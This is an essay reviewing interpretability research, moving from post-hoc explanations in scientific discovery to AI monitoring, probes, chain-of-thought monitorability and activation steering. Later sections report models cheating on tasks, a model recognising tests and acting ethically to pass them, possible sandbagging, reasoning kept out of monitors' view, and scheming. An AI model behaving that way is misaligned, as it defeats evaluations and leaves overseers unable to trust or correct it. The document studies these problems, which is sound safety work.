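Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right for people affected by decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on decisions made solely by machines, Article 86 plainly covers cases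 in which an official makes the final decision with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right.

Under the act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. Article 86 depends on that definition, so anyone who wants to use the right should check the act as amended. Article 86 requires an account of how the decision came about, which an organisation could give without telling the person what would have changed the result.

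## Using a model to make scientific discoveries

A scientist is usually interested in a model because of what it can teach her about something else, whereas loan applicants want to know about the lender's model because it made a decision about them. Suppose a model detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. It may rely on a sign of the disease that doctors have never noticed, and she may learn something about the disease by identifying that sign.

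Her reasoning has two links, which Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write as a chain:

phenomenon ← model ← explanation

The model approximates the phenomenon, and the explanation approximates the model. The scientist can check that the model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match what actually happens, and that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the model. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect results on both tests can't justify a claim about the phenomenon's causal, mechanistic or counterfactual structure, because neither test examines that structure.

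### Accurate models with the wrong structure

Oh and Jin's first example is a 2021 experiment by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee on neural networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps were faithful about the markers. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so anything that identified the source also indicated the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, where the source no longer indicated the diagnosis.

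A patient's posture is harder to rule out. It correlated with the diagnosis in both of the experiment's datasets, and Oh and Jin consider what would happen if it did so in every hospital that anyone could test. A model that recognises the disease and a model that recognises the posture would then make the same predictions about every available patient, so testing more patients could not tell the models apart. An ill patient who lay as healthy patients do would distinguish them, but by assumption no such patient is available. A scientist would have to create the case, perhaps by adding signs of disease to an image of a healthy patient, which requires already knowing something about the disease.

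Even a model that is right about every possible input may work differently from the phenomenon it predicts. Suppose a crystal grows by adding one atom, then two, then three, and so on. A model might always predict its size after n steps correctly by calculating n(n+1)/2. A faithful explanation would describe that calculation, but nothing in the crystal multiplies or halves numbers. If another model did add the atoms row by row, a scientist who believed its explanation would be right about the crystal. Oh and Jin say that she would be right only by luck, because the model with the formula also makes correct predictions and has a faithful explanation.

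### How much the argument proves

Faithfulness concerns only the model by definition, even when the explanation is a detailed circuit. Reliability concerns only outcomes, but it matters a lot which outcomes. Suppose a model correctly predicts what cells do when left alone and when a biologist switches off any gene. It then has the counterfactual relations between genes and cell behaviour right, and Oh and Jin count those as part of a phenomenon's structure. So their perfect model leaves the mechanism open, but it does predict what would happen if somebody changed the inputs, as long as people can change them. Oh and Jin could reply that experiments on cells are outside evidence, which they agree can fill the gap. That seems fair, and it suggests that scientists who want to learn about causes should test their models on experimental results.

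Existing models may do badly on such tests. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. The models' features reflected which genes belong to the same pathway and which proteins interact, but contained little about which genes control which. Kendiukhov's *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) traced how features in one layer affect features in later layers and compared the results with laboratory experiments that had suppressed individual genes. The traced circuits predicted the direction of the effect correctly 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Kendiukhov concludes that the models learned which genes are active together rather than which cause what.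 That is probably true, but circuits that misdescribe the models could also produce a poor result, and the comparison can't distinguish the two causes.

Oh and Jin's appeal to luck is the weakest part of the argument. They say that grounds can't justify a true belief if a scientist would have had the same grounds for a false one. But almost all evidence can also lead to false beliefs. A positive medical test is a good reason to believe that someone is ill, even though some healthy people test positive too, as long as that happens rarely enough.

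Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain protein plays a part in a disease. From experience with similar models, she expects a faithful explanation of a reliable model to name the protein 60% of the time if it does play a part, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If the explanation names the protein, the probability that it plays a part rises to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. This is some evidence, but not nearly enough to publish. Oh and Jin are still right that the two tests don't provide this evidence by themselves, since the 60% and the 20% come from her experience with other models.

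One could try to build the missing knowledge into the model by allowing only models whose parts match the known causes of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the phenomenon, but only because the builder put that structure there. The explanation also can't be trusted to describe the phenomenon in more detail than the builder specified, since the model may carry out each step differently.

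### Suggesting a hypothesis and supporting it

In the same example, faithfulness matters if the scientist uses the explanation as evidence. An explanation that has nothing to do with the model names the protein equally often whether or not the protein matters, so the probability that it matters stays at 10%. But if the explanation only gives her the idea of testing the protein, a well-run experiment is equally convincing whether or not the explanation is faithful.

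Oh and Jin similarly distinguish claims about how a phenomenon actually works, which the chain can't establish, from claims about how it possibly works. They add that a description of a model becomes a serious hypothesis only when it fits earlier theory, agrees with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or can be tested on the phenomenon.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding testable hypotheses in large collections of text. To learn what makes people click on headlines, for example, the researchers convert each headline into a list of numbers with a language model and train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite those numbers as a few active features. A regression then picks out the features that best predict clicks. Finally, a language model compares headlines that activate a feature strongly with headlines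 that don't, and its description of the difference, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", becomes the hypothesis.

A description can be a bad match for its feature, and Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much this costs. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have some property and texts that don't, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

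δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of the share of texts without the concept and the share without the feature)

Precision is how often the feature is active when the described concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Suppose that headlines with the feature beat their rivals 62% of the time and headlines without it 50% of the time, so S(feature) is 0.12. If precision and recall are both 95%, and the feature and the concept are each absent from 90% of headlines, δ is about 0.06 and the description keeps at least half of the effect. If precision and recall are instead 85%, δ is about 0.17 and the theorem no longer guarantees that the description keeps any of the effect. Movva and colleagues found 15 effects in the headline data, and all but one were between 0.09 and 0.16. For effects of this size, the theorem gives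 a useful guarantee only if the description is very accurate.

The method doesn't rely on that guarantee, because Movva and colleagues tested each description directly. They set aside some of the texts, had a language model label each one for the described concepts, and checked whether the concepts predicted the outcome. The features played no part in this test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports results for three collections:

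| Texts | Outcome to predict | Texts set aside | Significant hypotheses out of 20 | Best result of three rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy headlines | Which of two headlines got more clicks | 4,400 | 15 | 5 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | Star rating | 10,000 | 15 | 12 |
| Speeches in Congress | Speaker's party | 12,000 | 15 | 10 |

Some of the hypotheses were also new. An earlier team had produced five hypotheses about the same headlines and checked them with human readers. Those five predicted clicks with a score of 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the 15 new ones raised the score to 0.70.

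These hypotheses are about what predicts an outcome, not what causes it. Upworthy showed readers one of two headlines at random, so the wording must have caused any real difference in clicks. But two headlines for the same article usually differ in several ways, so an effect attributed to surprise may be due to something else. Testing the effect of surprise would require pairs of headlines that differ only in how surprising they are. The evidence about causes is weaker still for speeches and reviews. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for other known variables when they choose the features.

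Careful testing also matters more when hypotheses are easy to generate. Processing the speeches cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, so a researcher could easily generate thousands of hypotheses. If she tested 1,000 false ones at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would pass by chance. Movva and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25% when testing each set of 20, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for pairing large-scale generation of hypotheses with testing on the same scale. In biology, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labels the features of a model that predicts protein shapes and turns each label into a falsifiable prediction.

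### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have done worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts in text and at steering models, which led some researchers to give up on them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these failures all involve concepts that someone named in advance. To find out whether a text mentions dogs, a researcher can ask a language model or train a classifier, and a sparse autoencoder only adds a step that loses information. But finding out what predicts clicks requires a list of candidate concepts, which a sparse autoencoder provides and the simpler methods don't.

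They also argue that bad features are less of a problem for discovery than for detection. A feature for dogs that misses half the dogs is a bad detector, but if it suggests that dogs in headlines attract clicks, a researcher can label which headlines mention dogs and check.

This seems right about false suggestions, but a test can't reveal a concept that is missing from the list. Such omissions matter less here than in debugging, where they leave faults in the model. A sociologist whose autoencoder misses a pattern is no worse off than she was without the autoencoder, unless she concludes that the pattern isn't there.

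Peng and colleagues' other main example of discovery makes different demands on an explanation, because the model itself is being studied. Researchers at Anthropic asked a language model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme. The explanation of the model is the finding, with no further inference from the model to the world, so an unfaithful explanation would be a false result. The researchers therefore needed to intervene on the model to confirm their account, and they did.

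The distinction between known and unknown concepts is a useful guide, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing the results and support it mainly with two successes. They acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may yet prove useful for known concepts. They also acknowledge that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could accept their whole argument and still see little reason to study sparse autoencoders.

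### Teaching chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas from the program that human players didn't have and teach them to some of the world's best players.

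They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered, and looked for the sparsest direction that was at least as strong at every step of the better line:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the better and the worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero was avoiding.

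Most of the resulting directions were of no use, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they chose a version that seldom picked the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts remained.

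Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a move to provoke a small weakness near the opposing king so that it can give up its queen later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural move.

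The improvement is probably real, but it may not come from the concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that the lessons could have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. Their experiments with networks included a control for this, in which the networks learned less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions chosen for a concept. The grandmaster study had no such control, and it included only four players, though few others play at that level.

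The experiment scored a move as correct if AlphaZero would have played it, so it shows that the players learned to agree with AlphaZero. The claim that they learned something about chess depends on AlphaZero being right. That is a safe assumption in chess, because AlphaZero's results against strong opponents show how good its moves are. Few models in medicine have been shown to be that reliable.

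Teaching the grandmasters didn't require a faithful account of AlphaZero's reasoning either. They saw examples rather than descriptions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may not capture the concepts. A direction that sorted positions into instructive groups would have worked just as well, even if AlphaZero never used it to choose a move.

### Blood samples and pancreas slides

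Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to learn from a model whose answers need checking. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, examined Pleiades, a model of DNA and its chemical markings. A classifier used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and estimated which features mattered most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked the length of the fragments. Goodfire had expected the chemical markings to matter most, because earlier Alzheimer's research had focused on them.

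Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier that used only 11 measurements of fragment length, trained it on 81 people, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and a similar classifier that used the chemical markings scored 0.55. But with only 25 people, the 95% intervals were 0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79, so the difference could easily be chance. The simple classifier would have scored 0.78 even if the sparse autoencoder had been completely misleading, because the test doesn't depend on whether Goodfire understood Pleiades correctly. Goodfire calls this use of explanations "hypothesis triage", meaning that they help researchers decide what to test first.

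Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, used a similar approach to look for signs of type 2 diabetes in pancreas tissue, which pathologists can't reliably classify by eye. They collected tissue from 100 living patients having pancreatic surgery, 35 of whom had the disease, and trained models on images from 75 of them. On the other 25, the best model scored 0.956. They then used attention and attribution maps to find the parts of the tissue that the models weighted most heavily, measured those parts, and tested statistically whether they were associated with diabetes. They report that diabetes was associated with larger clusters of fat cells, smaller islets (the groups of cells that make insulin) and a change in the distance between the two.

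The maps would have been poor evidence by themselves. In images made with one staining method, the models paid more attention to fat cells in people without diabetes. With another method, they paid more attention to the fat-cell stain in people with diabetes. Klein and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods directly, and a scientist who treated either map as a finding about diabetes would have had to choose between them. Both maps did suggest examining fat cells. The measurements are more convincing, but they come from the same patients whose images suggested them, so a new group of patients would provide a stricter test.

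### Spotting an artefact before the experiment

Scientists arguably need faithful explanations even if experiments decide what is true. Experiments are expensive, and until one is run, only a faithful explanation can help to separate a discovery from an artefact of the model. In the X-ray example, a radiologist who saw the left-right markers highlighted would know at once that the networks had not found a new sign of Covid-19. An unfaithful explanation that highlighted the lungs because that looked sensible could have led to months of wasted research.

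Faithful explanations could save a lot of money when hypotheses are expensive to test. Suppose a laboratory has 50 candidate signs of a disease, of which five are real, and each costs £50,000 to test. Testing them all costs £2.5 million, or £500,000 per discovery. If faithful explanations let specialists discard 30 artefacts without losing a real sign, the testing cost falls to £200,000 per discovery. The same filter would hardly be worth using for the headline hypotheses, which cost almost nothing to test.

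A faithful explanation can reveal an artefact that ordinary testing can't. If posture correlates with the diagnosis in every hospital, a model that relies on posture will pass every test on new patients. But a radiologist who learns that it relies on posture has good reason to be suspicious. Oh and Jin are right that her suspicion comes from what she knows about X-rays, not from the explanation, though she couldn't have applied that knowledge without an accurate report of what the model was using.

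Faithfulness also makes a failed experiment more informative. If the explanation was faithful and a predicted effect doesn't appear, the scientist learns that the model predicts well by relying on something other than a cause. If she doesn't know whether the explanation was faithful, she can't tell whether to distrust the model or the explanation, which is the difficulty with the gene circuits.

This reply is weakest when the discovery would be most surprising, because a specialist can dismiss a feature only if she already knows something about it. Nobody had linked fragment length to Alzheimer's disease, so no expert could tell from Goodfire's explanation whether the model had found a sign of the disease or a difference in how clinics had handled the blood. Goodfire acknowledges that either is possible. A more faithful explanation of Pleiades wouldn't settle the question, but comparing blood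 from people with and without the disease might, if clinics had collected and stored all the samples in the same way.

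## Monitoring, steering and the dispute over mechanistic accuracy

Goodfire could rely on its test of the fragment-length classifier whether or not it understood Pleiades, and monitoring an AI system can rest on the same kind of evidence. A monitor is a person or program that watches a model and flags apparent misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task or deceiving a user. Whoever runs the monitor needs to know how often it misses misbehaviour and how often it raises false alarms, and can measure both without knowing how the model works.

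### Error rates on the cases that matter

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software by itself. The agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

b·t / ( b·t + (1 − b)·f )

where b is the share of actions that are harmful, t is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Staff would get 1,089 alarms a day, and 90 of them, or about one in twelve, would be real. The company may find this too expensive or too leaky, but it can decide from these figures alone. It doesn't matter whether the monitor follows the agent's reasoning or relies on some crude statistical cue.

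The error rates do have to hold for the actions the monitor will actually see. A monitor that caught all 50 harmful actions in a test could still miss almost 6% of actions of that sort, and the test doesn't measure how often it would miss other sorts. Real misbehaviour is rare, so researchers often have to train a model to misbehave to get examples, and those examples may not resemble the real thing. A better understanding of the model could therefore give the company a reason to expect the error rates to hold in untested cases. Researchers disagree about how much understanding that takes and whether anyone can get it.

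### Probes as monitors

A probe takes little extra compute to run as a monitor, because the model already computes the activations. A probe that predicts refusals shows only that a layer's activations carry information about refusal, which is all a monitor needs. The probe that identified parts of speech in BERT was a poor guide to how BERT predicts words, but it would make an excellent monitor for parts of speech.

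A probe can fail when the property it detects is only correlated with the property that matters. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe may predict refusals because some other concept, computed in an earlier layer, affects both the activations and the refusals. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect lies, using conversations in which she told the model to play a dishonest character. The probe may have learned to detect role play instead. It would then raise a false alarm whenever a novelist asked for a villain's speech, and miss lies the model told in ordinary conversations. Testing it on more conversations with dishonest characters would not reveal the fault.

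Probes for the same concept can also point in different directions if their training data differ. Joshi and colleagues describe each direction as a valid but partial view of the same representation. This is a problem for a scientist who wants to describe how a model represents honesty, but a minor one for monitoring, since the developer can run several probes or train one on all the data.

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would make probes more dependable. If an autoencoder's features are the concepts a model really uses, a probe built from a few of them should ignore accidental patterns in the raw activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that such probes would generalise better to unfamiliar data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that this prediction seems to have been largely false, so being able to name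 what a probe relies on does not appear to have made its error rates hold up better.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought is in ordinary language, so a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. By this definition, the text has to help a monitor predict something, such as whether the model cheated, even if it doesn't describe the computation behind the answer.

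OpenAI built 13 evaluations. Some change the model's situation, for instance by giving it a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of a few theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. But the results varied by type of behaviour. Monitorability was very low on one test of whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear, so an average over all 13 evaluations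 would mislead a company that was mainly worried about flattery.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a pattern that may explain some of this variation. In August 2025 it studied whether a monitor could detect models using clues to answer questions they couldn't otherwise answer. It reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. The text could reveal this without being a complete or fully accurate record of the model's reasoning. If a clue simply gives away the answer, a model can use it without writing any reasoning down, but if the clue takes some working out, the model does that in the text and leaves traces a monitor can find.

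This makes monitoring better suited to detecting elaborate plans than prejudice. A loan model can penalise applicants from a particular postcode without writing a word about it, while an agent that commits a fraud over many steps will probably have to write some of those steps down. METR used monitoring for a similar purpose when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating, and the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist, which made it more confident that the monitoring results were not misleading. The checklist was a sensible precaution because how much a chain of thought reveals depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which an outsider can't learn from the text.

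Researchers often call a chain of thought unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that changed the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since no short text can record everything a network computes. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other metrics. A monitor misses the omitted information either way, but the distinction affects how to fix the problem. More text may fill the gaps in an incomplete account, but it may only add errors to a false one. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", improved monitoring. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning the model wrote before it replied.

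### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation that reveals how a model decides should help someone to predict its other decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this in February 2026 on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question about one case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. An observer, which was another language model, then saw a second case that differed from the first in at most two features. It predicted how the first model would answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

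gain = ( accuracy with explanation − accuracy without ) / ( 1 − accuracy without )

For example, if the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The conclusion held when the observers read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 or Gemma 3, that had given the same answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. In the other four families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. The paper reasonably takes this advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained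 when the explanation came from a model with no access to the reasoning it was explaining. Different models may reason alike, so that one model's reasons are often true of another, or any sensible argument for an answer may help an observer guess what comes next. In either case, successful prediction is good evidence that an explanation is useful to a monitor, but much weaker evidence that it reports how this particular model reasoned.

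Some explanations misled the observers. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after seeing the explanation. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

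A monitor of everyday behaviour could work with error rates like these, especially if people check its alarms. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that its measure is an average, which may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. The models in the test also had no clear incentive to mislead anyone, and the paper leaves open whether the results would hold for a model with such an incentive.

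### Error rates that go out of date

A monitor's error rates are measured on a particular model and may not hold for newer ones, which are becoming harder to read. OpenAI reported in 2025 that two of its largest runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, had not noticeably reduced monitorability. Its later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), concludes more pessimistically that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more intelligent. The study used two measures, both of which OpenAI calls imperfect: how well models solve problems without a chain of thought, and how far they can control what their chain of thought contains. Better pretraining tends to increase the first, and reinforcement learning can increase the second.

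Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has reported GPT-6 Astra to be less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that tested its monitor on last year's model therefore has to test it again on the new one.

Developers can make models easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform nearly as well as a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) collects examples from leading systems in which the visible reasoning diverges from what the model then does, and offers a general account of why monitoring works or fails. In this account, training shapes the chain of thought to produce good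 answers, so the text is useful to a monitor only if training happened to preserve the information the monitor needs. The paper's additional training method aims to preserve more of that information without using feedback from any particular monitor. It improved the predictions of both chain-of-thought monitors and probes on three benchmarks. If the method works on the largest models, it may help monitors more than a better theory of how the model reasons would.

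### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Steering needs stronger evidence than monitoring, because a direction that correlates with a behaviour may have no effect on it, but steering may still not need an account of the mechanism. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers want. The measured rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and then deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass.

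Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector for evaluation awareness. To make such a vector, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in the relevant property and subtracts one set of activations from the other. During the tests, the team then changed the model's activations at each step:

h′ = h − α·v

Here h is the original activations, v is the vector and α sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, the measured rate of misalignment was roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed partly to find cleaner directions for concepts, did not produce a better one.

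Researchers could find that the 0% was unreliable without knowing how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test. The 8% is harder to interpret. The subtraction only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because the subtraction may have disturbed the model in other ways and caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size helps, for the same reason that editing random attention heads helped Wang and Veitch. Even if the 8% is quite inaccurate, the finding that the original tests overstated the model's good behaviour can still hold, but a forecast that the model will misbehave in 8% of similar situations outside the laboratory would be wrong.

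Joshi and colleagues say that this kind of steering identifies a way to control a concept, but doesn't show that the model itself represents the concept with that direction. The vector may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well. In their table of tasks, steering only has to find the right group of dimensions, but even that could fail here. If the vector also carried some of the model's general caution, subtracting the vector would produce misbehaviour that had nothing to do with tests. Joshi and colleagues also list as an open question when the effects of several such interventions add up, so a researcher who wants to subtract one vector and add another has to test the combination.

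Orgad and colleagues note that prompting often worked better than steering on the 2025 benchmark AxBench. Prompting gives control without an account of the mechanism, since a person who writes a prompt need not know anything about activations. The benchmark result is also a good reason to try a prompt first, as Nanda and colleagues recommend. But the advantage of prompting depends on the task. A prompt that assures a model it is not being tested may make it more suspicious, and Nanda and colleagues think it will be very hard to keep building tests realistic enough to fool the models. With Sonnet 4.5, changing the activations offered something that prompts and better data did not.

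### Judging interpretability by its tasks

Nanda and colleagues draw a general policy from cases like this one, applying the fit-for-purpose view to their whole research programme. Their team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now chooses a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) go well, then looks for a proxy task it can attempt on today's models. For example, the goal might be to stop future models from acting differently in tests, and the proxy might be to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model that has it. They judge a proxy by whether success on it would make them more confident that they were closer to the goal.

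The team's main cautionary example is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. A perfect score would have meant something, but nobody could say what a slightly better imperfect score would make possible. The team learned more once it tested the autoencoders on tasks. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features generalised poorly, and attempts to make a model forget things also went badly, but the features were good at revealing structure that no one had thought to look for. The team then gave the method a lower priority.

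Someone could accept all this and still want full understanding in the long run. Nanda and colleagues say they want their work to pay off within about ten years, and that they give special weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives in two to five. They regard ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and would judge it, like the others, by its results on tasks.

David Bau's defence of curiosity is less opposed to this than it first appears, because Nanda and colleagues agree that curiosity-driven research can be very effective. They advise starting in a promising setting, exploring for about two weeks, and then finding a task that could confirm any findings. But if Bau is right that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful, two weeks is often too early to judge, and researchers would drop some findings that would later prove useful.

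### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

The obvious danger in this policy is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would get a top score on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

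Even honest selection can have this effect. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 monitors on the same 50 staged lies, and each would catch 80% of such lies in the long run. There is about an 85% chance that at least one will catch 46 or more by luck, in which case the laboratory will announce a monitor that catches over 90%. Testing that monitor on 50 new lies would expose the mistake, but not the deeper problem if all 100 lies contained admissions.

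Joshi and colleagues focus their reply on this second problem. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. In the example of the role-playing liar, a probe that detects lies would give the same results as one that detects role play on every conversation in the benchmark. A thousand more conversations of that kind would not show which of the two the probe detects, but a few dozen honest role plays and a few dozen lies told outside any role probably would.

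Both sides cite the poor results of probes on sparse-autoencoder features. Nanda and colleagues see them as a reason to spend less time on sparse autoencoders. Joshi and colleagues attribute them to training data that did not vary enough to determine which features should carry over to new situations, and think their approach would have made the failure predictable. They accept that methods that merely work may be good enough for exploration, but hold that anyone who uses one where safety is at stake has to ask why it works and when it will stop working.

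The reply is right about the logic, but it doesn't solve the problem. The mathematical guarantees that Joshi and colleagues favour also rest on assumptions, for example that the concepts vary separately in the data. If the sentiment of a text always changes along with its topic, no guarantee can tell them apart, and somebody has to know enough to collect the missing cases. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the practical question is whether such assumptions hold once people use the model. Nanda and colleagues tell researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from what they care about, and what happens on different data, which is an informal search for the same rival explanations. For a monitor on a current model, the two approaches would mostly recommend the same extra tests. They differ over future models, because nobody can yet collect the cases that would rule out the rival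 explanations.

### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for understanding the mechanism because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see which changes would undermine it. He compares partial methods with fixing a broken program by changing settings until it works again, which gives no idea of when it will break next. Gao also thinks that behaviour alone may not distinguish a well-behaved model from one that is scheming, meaning that it only pretends to be well behaved, while a detailed view of the model's internals might.

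Gao disputes that the field lacks ways to measure progress. The 2022 circuit for the task with two names contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and was not meant to explain the rest of the network's processing. Gao's team has since trained small models to have simple circuits, and explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also used a stricter test, which replaced everything outside the circuit with average values from all the training text instead of only sentences for the task. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the new models were built to be readable. Gao also says that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of.

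One commenter on the essay objects that full understanding is unattainable because a person can't hold that much detail in her head. Even to answer one question about a model with certainty, she would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network would overturn her answer. If Gao settles for less than certainty, the commenter adds, it isn't clear why the project is still ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another commenter defends Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods find a signal and then optimise against it, which rewards models for hiding the signal, and that deeper understanding may hold up better under that pressure. That is plausible, but no one has yet understood a large model well enough to find out.

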